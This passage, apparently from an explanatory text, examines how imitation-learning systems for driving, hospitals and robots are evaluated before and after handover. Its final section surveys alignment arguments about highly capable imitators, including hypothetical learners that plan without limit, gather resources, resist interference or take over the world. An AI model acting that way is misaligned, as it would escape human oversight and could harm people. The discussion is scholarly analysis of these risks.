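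When a metric weights errors by a model's own uncertainty, a model that is confidently wrong gets a low weight on its worst errors. Aich and colleagues also took the weights from a single model and used them to score all the others, so the models under test couldn't improve their scores by being overconfident. The correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long they had trained the model that supplied the weights, which suggests that one model's uncertainty may be enough to find the difficult moments in a log.

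The researchers also tested the idea on two small real vehicles. One drove short indoor courses with traffic lights and moving toys in its path, and the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with all five closed-loop measures. The other, a modified radio-controlled car, drove a longer route through a pedestrian plaza. On that route, the weighted error best predicted success, but the unweighted error better predicted the driving score. The researchers have not tested the metric on full-sized vehicles.

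### Planners that never looked at the road

By 2023, many researchers were comparing driving systems on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes. Each system planned the car's path for the next three seconds, and researchers usually measured the plan's average distance from the human driver's path and how often the car would have hit something. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a very small network that received the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, but no camera or laser data.

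Without cameras, the blind network had an average distance error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading system that used them. The blind network collided slightly more often (0.19% against 0.14%), but the difference was only two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called their network "an impractical toy" and argued that the benchmark was at fault.

They found flaws in the scoring too. The collision test divided the world into half-metre squares, so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions. The command given to the planner was also based on where the car went later in the recording. If the car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds, the command was "left". This was common practice, but it revealed part of the path to every planner that used the command. Adding the command cut the blind network's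 error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the recent path from the blind network's inputs and introduced a measure of how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. They also tried a rule of continuing straight ahead at the current speed.

| Planner | Uses cameras | Uses the car's own motion | Distance error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
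|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Blind network | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

A rule of driving straight ahead had a lower distance error than either camera system had without motion data. This is less surprising given that the car was driving straight in 73.9% of the data. The new measure revealed the weakness of the straight-ahead rule, but only partly revealed that of the blind network, which still crossed the road edge less often than VAD did without motion data.

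Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect anything around the car, but its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its plans became absurd. VAD had been relying far more on the speed input than on the camera images.

The speedometer reading has the same flaw as the brake light that misled an earlier clone. In a log, it reflects what the driver has already seen, such as a red light ahead, but once the learner takes over, it reflects only the learner's own decisions.

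Closed-loop tests support this explanation. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced what it describes as the first public benchmark for testing planners closed-loop on real-world data. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that giving planners access to the car's own motion lowered a cloned transformer's score on this benchmark from 61.25 to 54.76, and a smaller cloned network's score from 54.90 to 53.64. When the researchers trained the smaller network by reinforcement learning in closed loop, the same information raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38. Motion data is therefore useful to a driver, and these results don't justify removing it from every model. The clones seem to have learned to misuse it because nothing in their training penalized them for following their own speed.

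*OmniDrive* (2025) found that motion data still greatly improved open-loop nuScenes scores across methods, and that planners built on large language models overfitted to it more easily.

### Short rollouts and full simulations

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds. Its basic score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC falls to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. Either failure makes the whole score zero. The other terms measure the time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A perfect plan scores 1, and an otherwise perfect plan that makes only 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92. A plan that passes an obstacle on the other side from the human driver can now get full marks.

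The other vehicles still follow their recorded paths whatever the model plans, so a driver whom the car cuts off won't brake or swerve. Bench2Drive, by contrast, runs the model through 220 short routes in CARLA, where other traffic reacts.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems evaluated on both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score in seven systems. The NAVSIM score, however, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score in eight systems, and the two benchmarks ranked only 3 of the 28 pairs differently.

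Two of those three disagreements involved SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. It was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. They may be right, but the explanation is doubtful because they also say that the version of the driving score they used reports slow driving separately.

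Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The lower correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them, which left little to separate them. The sample is also very small, and the same system's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run. Several simpler formulas gave exactly the same correlation of 0.90, so eight systems aren't enough to show which formula is best.

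Many tests fall between the two benchmarks. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives the car simulated camera images that change as it moves, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths. The learner faces the consequences of its own steering errors, but other drivers don't react to them. Another way to deal with equally good actions is to ask people to judge them. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one Waymo dataset includes a score based on human preferences, though it is still an open-loop score.

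### Whether more data improves both scores

The two scores might improve together as a single system gets more data, even if they rank systems differently. The evidence for this is mixed so far.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports on camera-based models trained on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The distance error in their predictions kept falling slowly as the data increased, and the last doubling reduced the error at three seconds from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. The models then drove two quiet stretches of simulated motorway. The distance they covered before leaving the road increased up to 256 hours of data, about 3% of the total, then levelled off at about one kilometre even though the predictions continued to improve. Neither a larger planning module nor altered training images helped.

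By contrast, a Waymo report, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), found that as researchers increased model size and data together, both prediction loss and the number of failures in simulated driving fell. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters and were trained on 447,000 hours of driving. In the simulator, some of the other vehicles reacted to the car. The researchers note that earlier comparisons mixed systems with different designs and training objectives, whereas they changed only the scale.

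This is good evidence that developers can use prediction loss as a guide when enlarging one design, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The closed-loop test partly measured imitation, because a scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. At each step, the system also generated 128 possible plans and chose one close to the rest, with an adjustment for progress that the researchers tuned separately for each model. This selection may have removed some odd predictions that would otherwise have caused failures.

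Test length may also matter. Each Waymo scenario lasted 30 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second takes 33 seconds to cover a kilometre, so a 30-second test could end just before the failure that stopped the motorway models from improving.

Better closed-loop scores can be misleading. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained clones on up to about 80,000 scenes, and their driving improved with more data up to about 20,000 scenes. When the researchers randomly removed some of the surrounding vehicles, which should have made driving easier, the clones did worse. This suggests that the clones had been using other vehicles as cues in ways that had little to do with avoiding them.

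The researchers also trained probes to read the network's predictions of other vehicles' movements from its activations. In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, the planned path usually became safer. The models could evidently use the right information, but an ordinary closed-loop score did not show that it was appearing too late.

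### Rankings that change when models take control

Following the car in front is a much simpler task, since the driver controls only acceleration. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) compared four models on 1,254 short recordings from a Chinese highway. One was a traditional rule with a few adjustable numbers. Two were clones, one that used only the current situation and one that had a memory. The fourth, AIDA, forms beliefs about the situation and chooses the acceleration most likely to lead to a preferred situation. The researchers trained each model 15 times from different random starting points.

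The open-loop score measured how well each model predicted the human driver's acceleration. For the closed-loop score, each model controlled the following car while the car in front replayed its recorded path, and the researchers measured how far the following car strayed from the human driver's position. The table ranks the models on new drivers in the lanes used for training.

| Model | Rank at predicting acceleration | Rank at staying close to the human's position | Collisions |
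|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 1 | 2 | In some versions |
| Clone with memory | 2 | 4 | In some versions |
| Clone without memory | 3 | 1 | In some versions |
| Traditional rule | 4 | 3 | None |

The clone with a memory fell from second place to last. Memory lets a network infer the driver's recent acceleration from changes in the gap, which may help it predict the log but mislead it when it drives. Wei and colleagues had left the car's speed out of the clones' inputs to avoid this kind of problem, but the comparison doesn't test whether adding memory reintroduced it.

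The traditional rule was the worst predictor but the only model that never hit the car in front. Collision rates also varied a lot between versions of AIDA that differed only in their random starting point, and the same was true of the clone with a memory. A designer therefore needs to test the particular network that will take over, as well as approving the training method.

Developers of robot arms face the same question when they choose which saved version of a policy to keep. The Waymo report says that roboticists still actively debate whether better open-loop scores lead to better closed-loop performance. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, prediction improved during training while control got worse, so choosing the version with the lowest loss would have meant passing over better controllers. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a tool-hanging robot show another difficulty.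 The number of predicted actions the robot carried out before looking again greatly affected its success, and a designer can change that number without changing the network or its score on a log.

### What to test before handover

A test on the log should include enough rare events and count each one individually. If a learner makes all ten stops in a log, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 stops without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. These must be separate stops, because ten braking steps within one stop are almost the same observation repeated.

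The learner's probabilities also need to be accurate, especially if it will ask for help when unsure. The designer should check calibration separately at crossings, near people and in other situations where a mistake would be serious, because a check over the whole log can miss errors there. The learner that always gave "straight ahead" a probability of 0.99 was perfectly calibrated over its long aisle, even though it ignored its camera.

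The log should also include situations that the expert would not normally reach. In the 2018 study, side cameras and steering noise made prediction error far more informative. The correct response to a side-camera view can be calculated from geometry, and the expert provides the correct response to steering noise. Altering the learner's inputs in other ways shows what it relies on. If blank images barely change its plans, it isn't ready to drive, however low its error. Removing nearby vehicles or changing the speed reading can expose other shortcuts.

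The learner then has to act in a simulator, among traffic that reacts to it, for long enough that its errors can build up. One closed-loop score may not be enough. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, the share of a journey that a network completed correlated at only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one score from real recordings with at least one reactive simulation, because simulated results depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns plans into steering and braking. Running the learner in shadow mode would also test it on live inputs, but wouldn't show the consequences of its actions.

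The simulator also needs testing, for example by replaying the operator's recorded commands in it. If the simulated forklift stops at the line but the real one slid half a metre past it, the simulator models the floor or the brakes incorrectly, and a learner that stops safely in simulation may not stop safely in the warehouse.

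## Field records from cars and hospitals

Live inputs can differ from both logged and simulated ones, so some developers test their software on live inputs while a person stays in control. This is called shadow mode in cars and usually a silent trial in hospitals. Outsiders can check much more of the hospitals' findings than of Tesla's, the carmaker best known for using shadow mode.

### What Tesla announced and what it reported

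In October 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, and that the system would first run in shadow mode, without controlling the car. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the system would gather data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents had it been in command. Elon Musk, the chief executive, hoped to persuade regulators with a statistically significant amount of this data. "Then we are at a point where we can allow it to take action," he said.

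The next day, Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* reported that the car would log only the occasions when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, and compare them with what the driver did. If this is literally true, the log would omit some of the most worrying disagreements, in which the driver brakes for a pedestrian and the software would have done nothing.

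Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under the California Code of Regulations, they must give the number of miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month. They must also describe each disengagement, when a person or the system ended autonomous driving, including where it happened, what caused it and who or what initiated it.

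In a letter to the California DMV for the year to December 2017, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing autonomous technology in shadow mode, and that it could use billions of miles of real-world driving data. Tesla added that the cars were not autonomous vehicles under California law and that nobody had driven them in autonomous mode, so the state's figures excluded their miles. For 2019, according to Electrek, Tesla reported one demonstration run of 12.2 miles with no disengagements and again pointed to shadow mode.

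*Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla again recorded no autonomous test miles on California's public roads in 2025. Vehicles with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles there in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026).

The developers behind those miles reverse the roles of shadow mode by letting their software drive, often with a safety driver ready to take over. After a disengagement, too, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed if the safety driver had done nothing. But the software drove the miles between disengagements, and it had to handle the results of its own earlier steering and braking.

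### What triggers a recording

A fleet of cars records far more than anyone could label, so the developer has to choose what to keep. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports an account by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, of how his team chose. While building a dataset for an object-detection network, they spent four months developing more than 200 triggers, which are signs that a scene might need attention. Dynamically Typed, an AI newsletter, gives the number as 221. Some triggers were conflicts, such as a camera and the radar giving different results. Others were difficult scenes, such as a tunnel entrance or a car with something on its roof.

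As the network improved, Tesla installed it in customers' cars in shadow mode and compared its output with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Only the comparison with the driver tests the software against the expert, and it is indirect because the network only detects objects. If the driver brakes hard when the network detects nothing on the road, the network may have missed an object.

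The team repeated the cycle seven times. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Tesla collected roughly a million ten-second clips. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 83,000 miles of driving, whereas Tesla had earlier said its fleet had driven billions. Judging by these accounts, the purpose of shadow mode had also changed. Musk had presented it as a way to show that the software was safe, but Karpathy's team used it to find training examples.

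Karpathy (2025), in *System and method for obtaining training data*, a European patent that belongs to Tesla, sets out one design for a trigger:

1. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of something the driving network handles badly, such as a tunnel exit.
2. They train a small classifier to recognize it from the activations of one of the driving network's own layers, such as the second to last.
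3. They send the classifier to the cars, where it scores what the cameras see.
4. If the score passes a threshold and certain other conditions hold, the car uploads the images, along with data such as its speed, steering and braking. One possible condition is that an automated driving feature has recently disengaged. Another limits recording to once every 30 minutes.
5. People label the images, and the engineers train a new driving network on them.

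A patent describes a design and doesn't prove that Tesla used it in this form. Any collection made this way would have two limitations as evidence of safety. The classifier selects clips for their difficulty, so finding an error in 100 of 400 uploaded clips wouldn't mean the network is wrong a quarter of the time. And because the classifier reads the network's activations, it may miss whatever the network fails to detect. If a grey mattress on the road produces the same activations as bare tarmac, the car won't upload the clip.

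A developer could instead use the learner's log loss as the trigger, and upload a scene whenever the software had given the driver's action a very low probability. This would catch the mattress if the driver swerved, but it would miss every scene where the driver and the software make the same mistake.

Outsiders have tried to learn more by examining the cars. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* (2017) describes what was running in the background, drawing on the work of a hacker known as "verygreen", who had extracted data from his own Tesla. Inspecting a car can show what software it runs and what data it sends out, but outsiders can only infer how Tesla scores the results. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard* reports that the log files cars periodically upload include Autopilot settings and whether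 the driver's hands were on the wheel. These logs help establish whether the person or the software was driving, but not what the software would have done in the driver's place.

To check the claim Musk hoped to make in 2016, an outsider would need the number of miles driven in shadow mode, the number of disagreements, and an independent judgement of whether the driver or the software was right each time. The counts of triggers and clips provide none of these, and California's reports leave out shadow-mode miles.

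### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on its current patients and hides the output from their clinicians. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in Nature Health in 2026, searched three databases for such trials from 2015 to 2025. It found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria.

The researchers used different names for their trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for the same thing, and a separate review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also uses "bridge-phase" evaluation. The researchers also ran the trials for different reasons and reported different things.

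Nearly all the papers in the Nature Health review reported technical measures such as precision, recall and AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Far fewer papers checked the model's output against what clinicians established about the patients on site, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. The papers also included relatively little about how staff would use the system.

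Hospitals have no formal guidelines for silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials focused on measures that weren't clinically useful. Project CANAIRI, an international consortium led by her co-author Melissa McCradden, is preparing guidance. McCradden wants silent trials to be mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool. She and her consortium colleagues want the trials to assess factors beyond accuracy, such as data security, fit with the hospital's workflow and fairness to local patients.

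Most of these systems predict a diagnosis or an outcome rather than what a clinician will do. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted, on admission, how long each patient would stay. It ran silently for six months in 2024, covering 1,052 admissions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service that looked for abnormalities on chest X-rays. Staff later reviewed its output and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents.

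These trials therefore give only indirect evidence about a learner that imitates an operator. One advantage they have is that the right answer doesn't have to come from the person at work. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what the radiologist wrote, so a silent trial with good follow-up can show that the model was right and the radiologist wrong. An action predictor is scored as wrong whenever it differs from the expert, even if the expert made the mistake.

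Hiding the output also prevents automation bias, in which people follow a machine's suggestion too readily, so the trial can't measure how large that bias would be. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent use can test a model's accuracy on incoming cases, its speed and reliability, but can't directly show whether the model would save pathologists any work.

### A model that predicted surgery

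*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to predicting a clinician's decision. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a model analysed ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys. Some of these kidneys recover on their own, and others need an operation to clear an obstruction. The researchers labelled a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it, so the model learned to predict a choice that surgeons and families make.

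On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients without telling the clinicians its predictions, and the AUC fell to 0.50. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the model flagged all 523 kidney scans, including the 387 from kidneys that weren't operated on.

The researchers first suspected that a difference in patients was the cause. The new infants were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and the balance of left and right kidneys was different. But giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main problem was the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the original images to PNG in the new ones. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised its AUC to 0.85.

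The researchers had found this fix by studying the first trial's data, so they needed new data to test it. They retrained the model with the first trial's data included and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients, where the AUC was 0.91. The model flagged about 73 of the 75 scans (97%) from kidneys that had surgery and correctly cleared 54% of the rest. The remaining scans, about 293, were false alarms, so only one flagged scan in five came from a kidney that had surgery.

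This result strongly supports running software beside people before relying on it. The silent trial revealed a complete failure that the test on held-out data had missed, without affecting any child's care. But the distribution shift it revealed came from the hospital's own image files. The shift that follows handover would begin only when clinicians acted on the predictions. If surgeons operated sooner on flagged infants, for example, fewer of those infants would come back for later scans with swollen kidneys, and the mix of patients in the model's input would change.

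### Shadow testing after a sandbox

Kwong and colleagues' trial found a fault that an earlier test had missed. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens when developers upgrade a robot's skills. Each new version of a skill first had to pass checks of its interface and permissions. It then ran in a sandbox, isolated from the working system, and then in shadow mode. It could control the robot only after these stages, and the system could still return to the previous version if the new one caused problems.

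The test covered six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. Installing every upgrade as soon as it was available gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged process had a success rate of 67.4% and no unsafe activations. When a skill's behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old version worked in 79.8% of cases.

According to the abstract, shadow deployment revealed "40% of upgrade regressions invisible to sandbox evaluation alone". This could mean that the sandbox missed 40% of all regressions and shadow deployment caught them, or that shadow deployment caught 40% of the regressions the sandbox missed. In the second case, both tests would have missed the other 60%.

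Either way, the faults were simulated. The robot worked in a physics simulator, and the researchers deliberately included bad upgrades, such as a skill that required permissions the safety policy didn't allow. The 40% therefore depends on which faults they included and how demanding they made the sandbox. Their shadow stage also ran in simulation, so it couldn't reveal differences between the simulator and a real workplace. Finding such differences is a large part of the reason for running shadow mode in real cars.

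### The result of the action nobody took

Shadow mode can record that the driver and the software disagreed, but not what would have happened if the software had acted. Suppose a driver swerves left around a cyclist when the software would have braked. The log shows that the swerve worked, but not whether braking would also have worked or whether a van behind would have hit the car. Musk's plan depended on this missing information, because judging whether the software might have avoided an accident requires knowing the outcome of an action the car never took.

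The driver may also be wrong. If the driver runs a red light, a score based on the driver's actions counts against software that would have stopped and in favor of software that would have run the light too. A reviewer who watches the recording can correct many of these scoring mistakes, but still has to judge or simulate what would have happened next.

Predictions about other road users don't have this problem. If the software predicts that the car in the next lane will cut in, the recording will show a few seconds later whether it did. Shadow mode can therefore test the software's predictions about other drivers much better than it can test the software's own driving, provided that the driver behaves much as the software would have. More cars will cut in if the software leaves a bigger gap than the driver did.

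When surgeons wait and an infant's kidney recovers, the record shows that waiting was enough, but when they operate, nobody finds out whether the kidney would have recovered by itself. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate varies with families' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changes in guidelines. If some of the operations are unnecessary, a model that matches the surgeons perfectly will recommend those too.

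*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials but treats causal off-policy evaluation as a separate need. Off-policy evaluation uses a log of one policy's actions to estimate how well a different policy would have done. A standard estimate for n cases is

V = (1/n) Σ [π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)] rᵢ,

where sᵢ is the patient's situation, aᵢ is the action the clinician took and rᵢ is the result. Suppose surgeons operate on 20 of 100 infants with similar scans, and 18 of the 20 do well. To evaluate a model that would operate on all 100, the formula gives each of the 20 a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and ignores the 80 who had no operation. The estimated success rate is 5 × 18/100, or 90%.

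The estimate is right only if the 20 were typical of the 100. If the surgeons chose the healthiest infants for reasons that aren't in the record, the other 80 might do much worse. And if surgeons never operate on a certain kind of kidney, the log contains no such operation to weight, just as the lift operator's log contained no press of the red button.

### Zero failures in n trials

Some safety records contain no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, it gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

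(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, the forklift learner needed about 300 stops without a miss to lower the limit on its miss rate to 1%.

The rule is a useful check on published results. Kwong and colleagues report that in the second trial, their model caught 100% of the scans from girls who had surgery, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But there were only six such scans, so by the exact formula, the miss rate could be as high as 39%. The approximation gives 50% because it is poor for such a small n. Some of the six scans may also have come from the same girl, which would leave even fewer independent trials.

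Qin and colleagues found no unsafe activations in 90 upgrades, from six rounds with each of 15 seeds. If the upgrades were independent, the true rate of unsafe activations could still be as high as about 3.3%. If the rounds within each seed are so closely related that only the 15 seeds count, it could be as high as 18%.

Driving records must cover a very large number of miles to show that a kind of crash is rare. If some kind of crash had never happened in California's 9 million test miles, the upper limit on its rate would still be about one per 3 million miles. That limit would apply to the average across many companies' systems, and one of them could be much worse than the rest.

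The much larger mileage recorded in shadow mode can't be used as n, because n has to count trials in which the software could have failed, and in shadow mode the software doesn't drive. So even if a system agreed with its drivers for 3 billion miles, the rule wouldn't limit its failures to one per billion miles.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee success, since the driver and the software can agree on an action that causes a crash. Two steering angles count as agreeing if they are close enough, and this tolerance can hide errors that would compound after handover. If a car's front wheels point 0.1 degrees too far to the left at 20 metres per second, the car will drift roughly three metres in five seconds unless something corrects it. In shadow mode, the driver makes the correction, so the log could show agreement for all five seconds.

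Counting each comparison as a trial would greatly inflate n, just as counting braking steps instead of stops would. A system that compares its output with the driver's ten times a second makes 36,000 comparisons in an hour, but an hour on a quiet motorway is closer to one trial. With one trial, the exact version of the rule excludes only failure rates above 95%.

Agreement does support a bound under much stricter conditions. Suppose that the actions are discrete, that the software always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that the world responds in the same way whoever is in control. If agreement means an exact match throughout a whole journey, the earlier reasoning about whole runs applies. The software in control could fail only on a journey where the driver would also have failed or where the two would have disagreed, so

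failure rate in control ≤ driver's failure rate + share of journeys with a disagreement.

After 3,000 independent journeys without a disagreement, the last term is at most about 0.1%. If the driver crashes once in 100,000 journeys, the software could crash up to 101 times as often as the driver. Reducing the last term to the driver's own crash rate would take about 300,000 journeys without a disagreement. Software that steers continuously is unlikely to match the driver exactly on even one journey, and any update that changed the policy would restart the count.

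## Arguments about far more capable predictors

Most of the failures after handover described so far begin with a learner's errors in predicting its operator. A far more capable learner might make almost no errors. Some researchers argue that it would be safe to put in control, because it would do what a person would do. Others argue that the ability to predict people that well could itself be dangerous. Nobody has built such a learner, so both sides rely mainly on argument.

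### Copying a person who has assistants

In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways of copying an expert. A liberal learner infers the expert's goals and pursues them, perhaps by methods the expert would never use. A conservative learner must do at least as well as the expert by every standard in a large class:

E[u(learner)] ≥ E[u(expert)] for every preference function u in the class.

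A forklift that saved two minutes by crossing the pedestrian lane would do better on speed but worse on keeping clear of people, so it would fail. With enough standards in the class, the learner has to imitate the expert closely. Christiano focuses on the conservative version because he doesn't trust evaluations based on inferred goals when plans are very different from the expert's.

To enforce the condition, developers can train a classifier to tell the learner's runs from the expert's, and train the learner to fool it. If no possible classifier can be right more than 51% of the time on an equal mix of the two, the probability of any outcome differs between learner and expert by at most two percentage points. That limit is strict enough for late deliveries but too loose for deaths, because it would allow a learner to kill someone once in 50 runs when the expert does so once in a million.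 The test also requires runs in which the learner acts, so developers can't use it while the learner only watches.

Christiano points out that the comparison works better for whole runs than for single steps. A classifier may easily distinguish a winning game from a losing one but be unable to distinguish a good move from a bad one. He suggests that the learner could copy explanations along with actions, or that one system could propose moves while another criticizes them.

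With conservative copying, the machine can only do a task that a person can already do in much the same way. Christiano proposes overcoming this limit by bootstrapping, in which the learner copies a person who has AI assistants that were themselves trained by copying assisted people. For example, a chess player might have assistants that evaluate moves and identify the key considerations. The learner copies the whole team's play, becomes a better assistant, and makes the next team stronger.

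Errors could accumulate along with skill. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody noticed, ten rounds would have nearly a 10% chance of introducing at least one. Christiano also notes that in some tasks, bootstrapping would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an expensive and unnecessary human in the loop.

### A catastrophe would be a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue more narrowly that an advanced learner trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A learner that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, whereas training pushes an advanced learner to imitate people closely.

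Random mistakes are unlikely to defeat this argument. If taking control required 100 particular actions, and a learner had a 1% chance of taking each by accident, its chance of taking all 100 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. Something would have to steer the mistakes towards a common goal, so most of the counterarguments Cohen and Hutter discuss involve a part of the learner that hijacks the rest.

The historical premise is weaker than it looks. After Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the paper, one reader accepted its conclusion but objected that the reason nobody has taken over the world is that nobody could. There are no data on what people would do with that much power. Similarly, in the pedestrian lane example, an operator's refusal to use the shortcut is evidence of a rule only if the shortcut was available.

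A defender replied that people with $10 million have little reason to risk it for $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share their lack of interest. The objector thought that at least one person in ten would take the $10 trillion without other people's consent if they could keep it. The objector also thought that imitators are probably safe because they won't be very powerful, but this would offer little reassurance if developers ran millions of fast copies.

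This objection is weaker against the premise about extinction, because that premise depends on what people want. Someone who wanted power over others would still rarely want everyone dead, including their own family. But Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't cover tyranny, which can do great harm without causing extinction.

### Other explanations of the same behaviour

Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments against their conclusion. They rewrote each one from a longer or less complete original. In three of the arguments, the learner adopts a false explanation of its data and later acts on it.

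*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn roughly the planning process behind their decisions, but perhaps not exactly. If people plan over a limited period, the learner might learn to plan over an unlimited one. Such a planner could have reason to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its goal.

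In Cohen and Hutter's version, "achieve X optimally" is a simpler rule for the learner than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that the simpler rule contradicts the data, because an optimal planner would take over the world to be sure of success, and no human has behaved like that in any context. Even if a few recorded tasks contained only optimal actions, explaining those tasks by one rule and everything else by another would be needlessly complicated.

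Krueger's original argument is harder to dismiss because it requires only that the learner fail to pick up a limit, such as how far ahead the expert plans. Suppose a forklift operator's choices affect nothing beyond that day's deliveries. A planner that looks one day ahead and one that looks 50 years ahead will drive identically, so nobody could tell them apart from a log of the driving. They would behave differently only if the machine were given control of something with longer-term effects, such as a bank account. A record of many people's whole lives would be more informative, because people spend their savings and leave work unfinished, which is evidence of how far ahead they plan.

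Krueger was uncertain how much the problem matters. He said that small errors in imitation might be harmless and that developers might restrict the learner to models that can't plan. When Cohen later presented the elimination argument to him, Krueger called it very good but remained worried about neural networks. He thought a network might learn to plan in general before it learned how people's planning is limited, and that it would be dangerous during that period. Cohen thought this was less of a concern if developers used the network only after training was finished.

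Christiano's 2016 argument concerns a predictor that considers a vast range of explanations for its data. One explanation is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting human behaviour, hoping somebody is running a predictor on that behaviour. Their broadcast matches the data until a false prediction would help them take control of our world. Christiano thinks this might apply to the systems people eventually build, but doesn't claim that it probably will.

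The dispute is about complexity, because this kind of predictor halves an explanation's prior weight for every additional bit needed to describe it. The beings supposedly choose their broadcasts at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. Cohen and Hutter compare this with the direct explanation that the data come from a random world of that type. Both explanations must specify which world it is and where in it the observations come from. The broadcast explanation must also describe the beings and their reasons for such an impractical scheme. If that took 30 extra bits, its prior weight would be about a billionth of the direct explanation's.

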